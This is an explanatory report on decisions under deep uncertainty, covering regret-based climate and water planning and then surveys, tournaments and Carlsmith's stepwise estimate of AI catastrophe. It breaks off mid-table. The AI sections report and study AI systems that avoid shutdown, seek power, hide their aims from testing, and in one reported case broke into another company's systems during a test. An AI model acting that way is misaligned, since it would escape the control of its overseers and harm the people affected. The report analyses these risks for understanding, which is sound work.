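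In California, three of the six unknowns mattered, and only in combination. The plan became too expensive if rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Managers can plan for this one dry future much more easily than for 120 separate failures.

The fourth step was to make the plan *adaptive*. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to monitor, and what to do if a warning sign appears. The agency would take the same early actions as before, but every five years it would compare projected supply with demand and act if the gap had grown too large. This change alone reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30.

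Finally, the analysts showed the agency the trade-offs. Adopting every early improvement would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures. Lempert and colleagues report that it won support even from people who doubted climate change, who needed to agree only that the region should be ready for a dry future.

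Most of the improvement came from the promise to review the plan, so the plan will do that much better only if the agency notices the gap and closes it in time. The same is true of the three climate policies. Suppose the government starts with A but spends 5 on monitoring and preparation, which lets it switch to rapid cuts early enough to reduce its loss in the severe future from 200 to 70. Including the extra spending, the revised policy loses 5, 45 and 75 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 15, compared with 20 for B.

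The first adviser expects to lose 9.6 with the revised policy, only 2.4 more than with A. The second expects to lose 31, less than with any of the original three. The third expects to lose 62, 2 more than with C. All three could accept the revised policy without agreeing on the probabilities. But if the warning comes too late, the severe loss is 205.

Scenario discovery can also show what people have to believe to prefer one option to another. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that if the guarantee lapsed, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 unknowns. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack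 causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. In the model, the guarantee cost taxpayers less than letting it lapse if Congress covered almost any share, so legislators did not have to predict the exact share.

### One hundred climate-economy models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues used regret to compare paths for global carbon dioxide emissions. Economists usually study such paths with *integrated assessment models*, which combine a climate model with an economic one. The team took five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the damage from warming, all based on published work. Combining them in every possible way gave 100 model structures.

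The researchers handled parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty differently. Within each model structure, they gave many of the uncertain parameters probability distributions and averaged over them, but they assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves. For each structure, they found the path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300 that produced the highest expected welfare, then tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 structures. A policy's regret in a given structure is the welfare it loses compared with the policy designed for that structure. They defined the most robust policy as the one with the smallest maximum regret.

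That policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. Under it, peak warming averages about 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the structure. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and structure, the average is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. When the team gave every structure equal probability, the policy with the highest average welfare reached net zero nearly 30 years later than the robust policy.

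The robust policy is strict because emitting too much can be far more harmful than emitting too little. Exceeding the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The worst cases come mainly from a damage model based on a 2015 study by Burke and colleagues. In that model, warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up year after year. The model appears in 20 of the 100 structures, so it gets a fifth of the weight in an average, but it can determine the minimax-regret result however unlikely it is.

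Yet the 30-year gap may not be entirely due to regret aversion. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the lowest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. They take this as a sign that the exact form of regret matters little in the near term. But ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average welfare, because regret is the best achievable welfare in a structure minus the policy's own welfare, and the best achievable welfare doesn't depend on the policy being tested. In the three-policy example, the average losses are 80, 45 and 60 and the average regrets are 48.3, 13.3 and 28.3, so the difference is always 31.7.

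The policy with the lowest average regret is therefore the one among the 100 with the highest average welfare when every structure counts equally, so plain averaging also leads to 2050 if the choice is limited to those 100. The later date belongs to a policy designed for the average, and that policy was not among the 100. Some of the gap may therefore come from the list of candidates. The date of full decarbonisation is also a crude measure, because two policies can eliminate the last few per cent of emissions decades apart and still have similar total emissions. A more direct test would be to add the averaged policy to the list and calculate its maximum regret.

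The study is also less informative about the danger of cutting emissions too fast. It includes five damage models, but its two cost models are versions of the same one and differ only in when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. This set of models is more likely to reveal regret from doing too little than from spending too much. The study acknowledges that few cost models were available. Using a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, did not change its main conclusion. But none of its policies can change in response to new evidence, although that ability helped most in the California plan.

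### How the list of options and futures affects the result

Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, D, an expensive technology that pays for itself only if climate change is severe. It loses 100 in the mild and middle futures and nothing in the severe one. The smallest possible loss in the severe future therefore falls from 60 to 0, which raises the regret of the other policies there. The largest regrets become 200 for A, 80 for B, 60 for C and 100 for D, so the minimax regret rule now selects C. Adding D changes the choice from B to C, even though D is not chosen and B and C would do as well as before.

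The 2026 climate study largely avoids this problem because its list of policies already includes the best one for each structure. Another path of emissions cuts within the same limits could not beat the best policy in any structure, so adding it would not change the regret of the others. A different kind of option could change their regret, such as a technology that allowed faster cuts than the researchers had assumed.

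The ranking also depends on which futures the analyst lists. With three futures, B had the lower average loss. Suppose the analyst instead describes four versions of the severe future, all with the same losses, alongside one mild and one middle future. The average loss is then 62.5 for B and 60 for C, so C looks better. The ranking changes only because the severe future now has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third.

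A single extreme future can change the choice under minimax regret, although duplicates do not. Suppose the analyst adds a future in which A loses 500, B loses 200 and C loses 70. The largest regret for B rises to 130, and the rule leads to C. The choice therefore depends on whether the analyst considers this future plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgment of probability.

Rennels and colleagues had to make such a judgment about the growth model. In the original version, warming helps cold countries, and over several centuries the gains to places such as Mongolia and Finland can reach thousands of times their baseline output. They capped gains at 500 per cent of a country's baseline output. The cap seems sensible, but they ruled out some futures because the results were hard to believe.

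Rules that focus on the largest loss or regret also tend to favour caution. In 1997 Woodward and Bishop applied the maximin rule to a climate-economy model with one catastrophic and one ordinary scenario. The best policy under this rule was to act as if the catastrophic scenario were correct and change course later if the ordinary one proved correct. But if the first of the three advisers is right, choosing the more cautious B instead of A increases the average loss by 15.2. Heal and Millner point out that rules without probabilities also ignore useful information, such as the evidence that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to be below 1°C. They think these rules are better suited to local decisions about adapting to climate change, where forecasts are least informative.

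### Whether good enough is the right standard

RAND's researchers usually recommend a form of satisficing in which planners look for a policy with small regret in a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad find little evidence that this method leads to better decisions, because it is new and the policies take decades to show results. Evidence that traditional methods fail under deep uncertainty does not show that this one is better than other alternatives. One of its developers, Robert Lempert, and his colleagues accepted in 2006 that the claim that it does better needed empirical testing. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in California, for example, was a simulation result and does not show that the region will have enough water in 2030.

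They also suspect that the method relies on hidden probabilities. An analyst who prefers a plan that succeeds in 170 of 200 futures to one that succeeds in 80 seems to treat the futures as equally likely. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their measure of robustness gave the same ranking as assuming equal probabilities and scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to answer when analysts count futures, since exactly one of them will happen. They think it is easier to answer when analysts count probability distributions instead.

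RAND's researchers can reply that the number of failures is only a summary and the main purpose is to find out when a plan fails. In a 2000 study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 futures to compare carbon taxes alone with carbon taxes combined with subsidies for low-carbon technology. They mapped the results against the probability of serious climate damage and the probability that market problems would slow the spread of new technology. The combination did better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A reader with firm views on either probability could use the map without giving every future equal weight. This reply works well where a few conditions explain most of the failures, but it does not help an official who has to compare plans by their number of failures.

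Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better argument for satisficing from voting theory. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly, the tax wins with 40 per cent of the vote to 30 per cent for each version. The combination would win if people could vote for every option they found acceptable. Choosing the policy that is best in the most futures is like the first kind of vote, and choosing the one that is good enough in the most futures is like the second.

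This argument works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which options are available, but a limit on regret does. With a regret limit of 30, B is acceptable in all three futures without D, but only in the mild and middle ones once D is added. With a limit of 80 on the loss itself, B and C are acceptable in every future with or without D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit on loss, especially for global catastrophes. If an unpreventable runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

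RAND's 2003 book defends regret by arguing that leaders want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. Many officials do want this, which explains why D might matter to them. But if the aim is to limit the harm people suffer, it is hard to see why D should change the choice between B and C.

In 2006, Lempert and his colleagues described robust decision making as a way to set out the main trade-offs for people to consider, and wrote that it "does not determine the best strategy". This weakens the objections to any single decision rule, because officials can compare the results of several. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that analysts need some idea of what makes a decision good to know which trade-offs to show.

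A fixed limit has difficulties too. A policy can meet it even though another policy would do better in every future, so Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the limit as a minimum requirement and choosing among the remaining options on other grounds. They also leave open whether a voting method without a limit would be better. Somebody also has to set the limit, and the result depends on where it is set. At 80, B and C both pass in every future, and at 70 only C does. At 50 no policy is robust, because A and B fail in the severe future and C fails in all of them. The government would then have to find a new policy, accept a larger loss, or decide which futures it is willing to be unprepared for. It can debate the size of an acceptable loss without estimating probabilities, but it will find it hard to decide which futures to leave out without considering how likely they are.

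## Surveys and tournaments on AI catastrophe and how far the experts differ

Officials who have set a limit on acceptable losses will still find it hard to choose which futures to prepare for without some idea of how likely each one is. Pollsters and forecasting researchers have collected probabilities of AI catastrophe from thousands of people, and the answers run from zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. Part of this range reflects real disagreement, and the rest comes from how the pollsters defined a catastrophe, the period they asked about, the conditions they set and who replied.

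### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest of these polls. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

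In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 respondents. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

The answers depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than for the general question, even though one route to an outcome can't be more likely than all the routes together. Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A further question asked what would follow if AI outperformed humans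 at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an advocacy paper, reports that 38 per cent of respondents to this question gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Grace and colleagues found that this share ranged from 38 to 51 per cent across the survey's questions.

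AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the team invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and the team analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1 and 25 per cent.

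With a response rate this low, the result depends heavily on whether worried people were more likely to reply. If the 90 per cent who did not reply would have given an average answer of 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. There may also be a bias the other way, because the people who ran the survey think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on.

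Researchers can think catastrophe is fairly likely without making it their main worry. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer.

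### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament to see what happened when people argued about their forecasts, which they don't do in a survey. It recruited 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, exchanging written arguments. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

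Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent. The institute also asked about a *catastrophe*, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2.1 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI specialists.

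The two groups' views barely moved closer over four months of discussion. This suggests that the gap did not come from facts only one side knew, since sharing them should have narrowed it. The researchers also found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually high forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. Because the two sides mostly agreed about the near future, events in the next few years could do little to show which side was right about the century.

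In 2025 the institute checked forecasts on 38 of the questions with short deadlines in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well, and accuracy was unrelated to how worried people were about the long run.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On this result alone, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally should have shifted to giving the specialists 79 per cent of the weight and the superforecasters 21 per cent, because 8.6 is 79 per cent of the sum of the two forecasts.

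But that is evidence for the specialists' view of how fast AI learns mathematics, and much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people. Cooke's calibration questions have a similar limitation. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. For extinction the lack is permanent, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast that came true.

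### The concerned and the sceptical

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a study that opponents design and carry out together. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read the other side's best material, talked for weeks and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

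At the end of the study, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Neither group had changed its estimates much, so misunderstanding apparently explained little of the gap. The study was a better test of this than the tournament, but it had so few participants that its medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

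The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point, or 5 per cent.

Evidence that both sides take seriously need not bring them to agreement. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives the finding a 40 per cent chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 20 to 26 per cent if it came and lower it to 16 if it didn't. A sceptic gives it a 20 per cent chance, and would raise his estimate from 0.12 to 0.4 per cent or lower it to 0.05. (These figures are invented, but each person's two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one,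 as they must.) If the finding comes, both become more worried, and whether they seem to move closer together depends on the scale. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 26, but her estimate falls from 167 times his to 65 times.

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics therefore expected AI to do severe harm eventually, but doubted that it would happen this century or be as final as extinction. The researchers concluded that the dispute came mainly from different long-run expectations and broader differences in worldview, such as how much evidence one needs before expecting a sharp break with history.

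### Tools and agents

Field asked 111 people which claims about AI they accepted. Most had academic jobs, and about a tenth worked on AI safety. He found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool that they can turn off if it misbehaves, and they think talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second think sufficiently advanced AI becomes an agent that tries to preserve itself and gain control.

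On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI scored 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. The statement that the risks are overstated scored 1.57 and 3.27, respectively. Yet 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These clusters look a lot like rival models. Somebody who expects a tool will estimate the chance of misuse or accident, and somebody who expects an agent will estimate the chance of losing control of it, so their percentages come from different models, as with the two dioxin curves. Experiments can address some of these beliefs, such as whether systems resist being shut down. Others are harder to test in advance because they concern systems more capable than any that exist.

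Field found that the least worried people also knew least about safety research. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He suggests that explaining such concepts would help. But the worry could come first, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship programme Field belonged to. In the adversarial collaboration, which is stronger evidence on this point, the sceptics learned the arguments and stayed sceptical.

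### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. Its most recent results on catastrophe, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defines catastrophe much as the tournament did, as the death within a five-year period of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at its start, with AI as the direct cause.

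The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probabilities.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Experts also gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, so they attributed most of the danger to AI.

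Much of a disagreement about overall risk can come from different views of how likely each scenario is. Suppose two people accept both figures for 2100 and treat the scenarios as the only possibilities. If one gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, her estimate of the overall risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. If the other gives it an 80 per cent chance, his is 8.4 per cent. They disagree only about which scenario will happen, and by 2030 they will know which was closer to the truth. Two people who agree that progress will be rapid but put the resulting risk at 0.1 and 20 per cent would take much longer to settle their disagreement.

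Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow into a catastrophe. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first, so part of the dispute over AI risk is about how governments behave.

### Comparing like with like

The table below sets out the main medians for harm from AI.

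| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
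| AI specialists, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned specialists, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

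The specialists' 12 per cent for catastrophe is about 32 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction. The difference in outcome contributes as much to this gap as the disagreement between the groups. The superforecasters' own median rises by a factor of 5.6 when the outcome changes from extinction to catastrophe, and the specialists' figure for catastrophe is another 5.6 times higher.

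Estimates based on different definitions also can't always be converted into one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count for the 2026 panel, but not in the AI Impacts surveys if humanity recovered. The surveys would include a permanent AI takeover that killed no one, which the panel would exclude, so neither estimate is an upper or lower bound on the other.

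Probabilities can look alarming when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of human extinction.

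The panel's experts gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies about a 16 per cent chance by that year. If the Delphi study's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one happening, even though the study's threshold for harm is no lower than the panel's. The two results are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely or the Delphi experts counted harms, such as the concentration of power, that the panel would not attribute to a single AI-driven event. Otherwise the two groups disagree widely about the next five years, and their disagreement is much easier to resolve than the dispute over extinction.

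Sarma and colleagues also conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AI but leave a substantial part unexplained. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The sceptics and the concerned specialists, for example, used the same definition and deadline, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

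### Whether the estimates have moved

The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next even when few people change their minds. If most answers near the middle are either 5 or 10 per cent, the median doubles when the share of respondents answering 10 or more rises from 48 to 51 per cent. The evidence therefore points to a modest rise in concern.

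Both this survey and the 2026 panel came too early to measure the effect of that summer's events. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers' knowledge, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

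Several well-known researchers then gave their own views. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no stated deadline. It adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

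These figures are even further apart than they look because they cover different periods. If the risk is constant, a 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, while a 70 per cent chance over three years is about 33 per cent a year. But Williams's figure assumes that nobody acts, so he might give a much lower one without that condition. Journalists report striking statements by prominent people, so a cluster of such statements in one month can't show whether the typical researcher has changed their mind.

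Journalists at Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, we cannot tell whether these shares had risen.

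Over a longer period, the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel offer the closest comparison, because both used a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity. In 2022 the AI specialists put the probability of catastrophe at 12 per cent. In 2026 the median expert put it at 10 per cent, even assuming rapid progress. This suggests that four years of faster progress than either group had expected did not greatly raise expert estimates of catastrophe, though it doesn't show that concern fell, because the institute recruited the two groups differently.

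### Pooling 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent

Suppose an official wants to combine a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent and a concerned specialist's estimate of 20 per cent into one number. The simple average is 10.05 per cent. The main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the sceptic's are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, and the specialist's are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0158. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, about 1.6 per cent.

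The pooled risk differs by a factor of more than six depending on the pooling rule, even though both people's estimates stay the same. Among the fine-particle experts, removing any one of them changed the average by at most 8 per cent. For AI catastrophe, the choice of rule affects the pooled risk more than most of the evidence anyone could hope to collect.

If the official thinks that one of these two people has the correct probability but can't tell which, she should average their figures with equal weight, which gives 10.05 per cent. The low figure hardly affects this average. If the sceptic had said 0.001 per cent, the average would still be about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.16 per cent.

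The geometric mean of odds changes substantially when an estimate moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is a real difference of opinion. It also gives the same result whether the official averages the estimates before or after updating on new evidence, unlike the arithmetic mean. Suppose both people learn of a test result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1 per cent and the specialist's to 71 per cent, for an arithmetic mean of 36 per cent. But if the official averages first and then applies the same evidence to 10.05 per cent, she gets 53 per cent. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 13.7 per cent in either order.

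On the other hand, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, and a single answer of 100 per cent makes it 100 per cent. The AI Impacts data contain both, so an analyst would have to replace them with something like 0.01 and 99.99 per cent, and the result would depend on the replacements. Also, if each person divides the risk between misuse and loss of control, the averages of the two parts add up to the average of the whole, which is generally not true of geometric means of odds.

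Neither rule accounts for how much the two people's evidence overlaps. If they had started from a shared estimate of 1 per cent and then found entirely separate evidence, the official should apply both adjustments, which gives about 2.4 per cent. If they had started from 10 per cent instead, the same two answers would imply about 0.2 per cent, because the sceptic would have needed strong evidence to lower the estimate that far. In practice, AI researchers have read many of the same arguments, and nobody knows where each of them started.

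The median can handle zeros without replacing them, which is probably why most of these studies report it. But with two people it is the same as the average, and with thousands it doesn't reflect how extreme the outer answers are. Weighting people's answers by past performance might help in principle, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to views on the long-run risk, so there is little to base the weights on. Publishing all the answers, as the consultants did for fine particles, at least lets readers see what the pooled number leaves out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* similarly recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents when reporting its survey's forecasts of AI progress.

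### What the spread measures

The middle 90 per cent of researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers between 0 and 70 per cent. This range describes the opinions of those who replied, and it does not mean that the true risk has a 90 per cent chance of lying between those figures. Inviting a different group of researchers would change the range even if the risk from AI stayed the same.

The margin of error on the mean doesn't measure uncertainty about the danger either. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the standard error in 2023 was about 0.6 points, so 16.2 per cent is a precise estimate of the average opinion among people like those who replied. Like the narrow limits on the arsenic estimates, the standard error reflects only sampling and leaves out the chance that the whole group is wrong. Tripling the sample would shrink it further without adding to what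 we know about the danger.

A narrow spread can be equally misleading. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The answers varied far less than the researchers' had. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls. If 241 models repeat one survey result, they add no evidence to it. People who read the same few books and attend the same conferences can have this problem in a milder form.

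The disagreement among experts is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, mostly about which model is right, rather than variability like the differences in people's arsenic intake. When one researcher says 1 per cent and another says 25, they are talking about the same future, not the risks to two groups of people, so an official cannot use their answers to find a higher-risk group to protect first. If everybody learned how advanced AI would behave, the differences between their answers should largely disappear.

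A single percentage also doesn't show how much its author knows. Someone who has studied the question for years and settled on 20 per cent gives the same answer as someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 40. The fine-particle experts each gave five percentiles, which showed how confident each one was, but respondents to most AI surveys give only one number. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made his uncertainty explicit when he spoke to the BBC in September 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

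## AI risk estimates built from chains of steps

Some researchers estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by splitting the path to it into steps, estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. This shows the reasoning that a single percentage would leave out. If a burglar has a 50 per cent chance of climbing a wall and then a 20 per cent chance of forcing the door, his chance of getting in is 10 per cent. The 20 per cent has to describe burglars who have already climbed the wall, because they may be better than most at forcing doors.

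### Carlsmith's six steps

One of the most detailed estimates of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He asks whether, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

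| Step | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
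| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion. He thinks the second step could fail because collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning as agents do. He is less sure about the third. A system that avoids seeking power in every situation seems very hard to build, but developers may need only one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He also expects testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they hide their aims.

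At the fourth step, he expects smaller accidents to warn people before the damage reaches $1 trillion, but he doubts that the least careful developers will hold back. Damage of $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so at the fifth step he thinks people might still regain control. He admits he had not thought much about the sixth step.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the steps. Treating the first two steps as certain and keeping his other numbers gives 9.9 per cent, so faster progress in AI could account for most of such a rise. When Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and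 is not limited to power-seeking, so it may not be a further increase.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the argument. The table shows the ten reviewers who put numbers on at least five of the six steps. They chose their overall figures themselves, so these need not equal the product of their numbers for the steps.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
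|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
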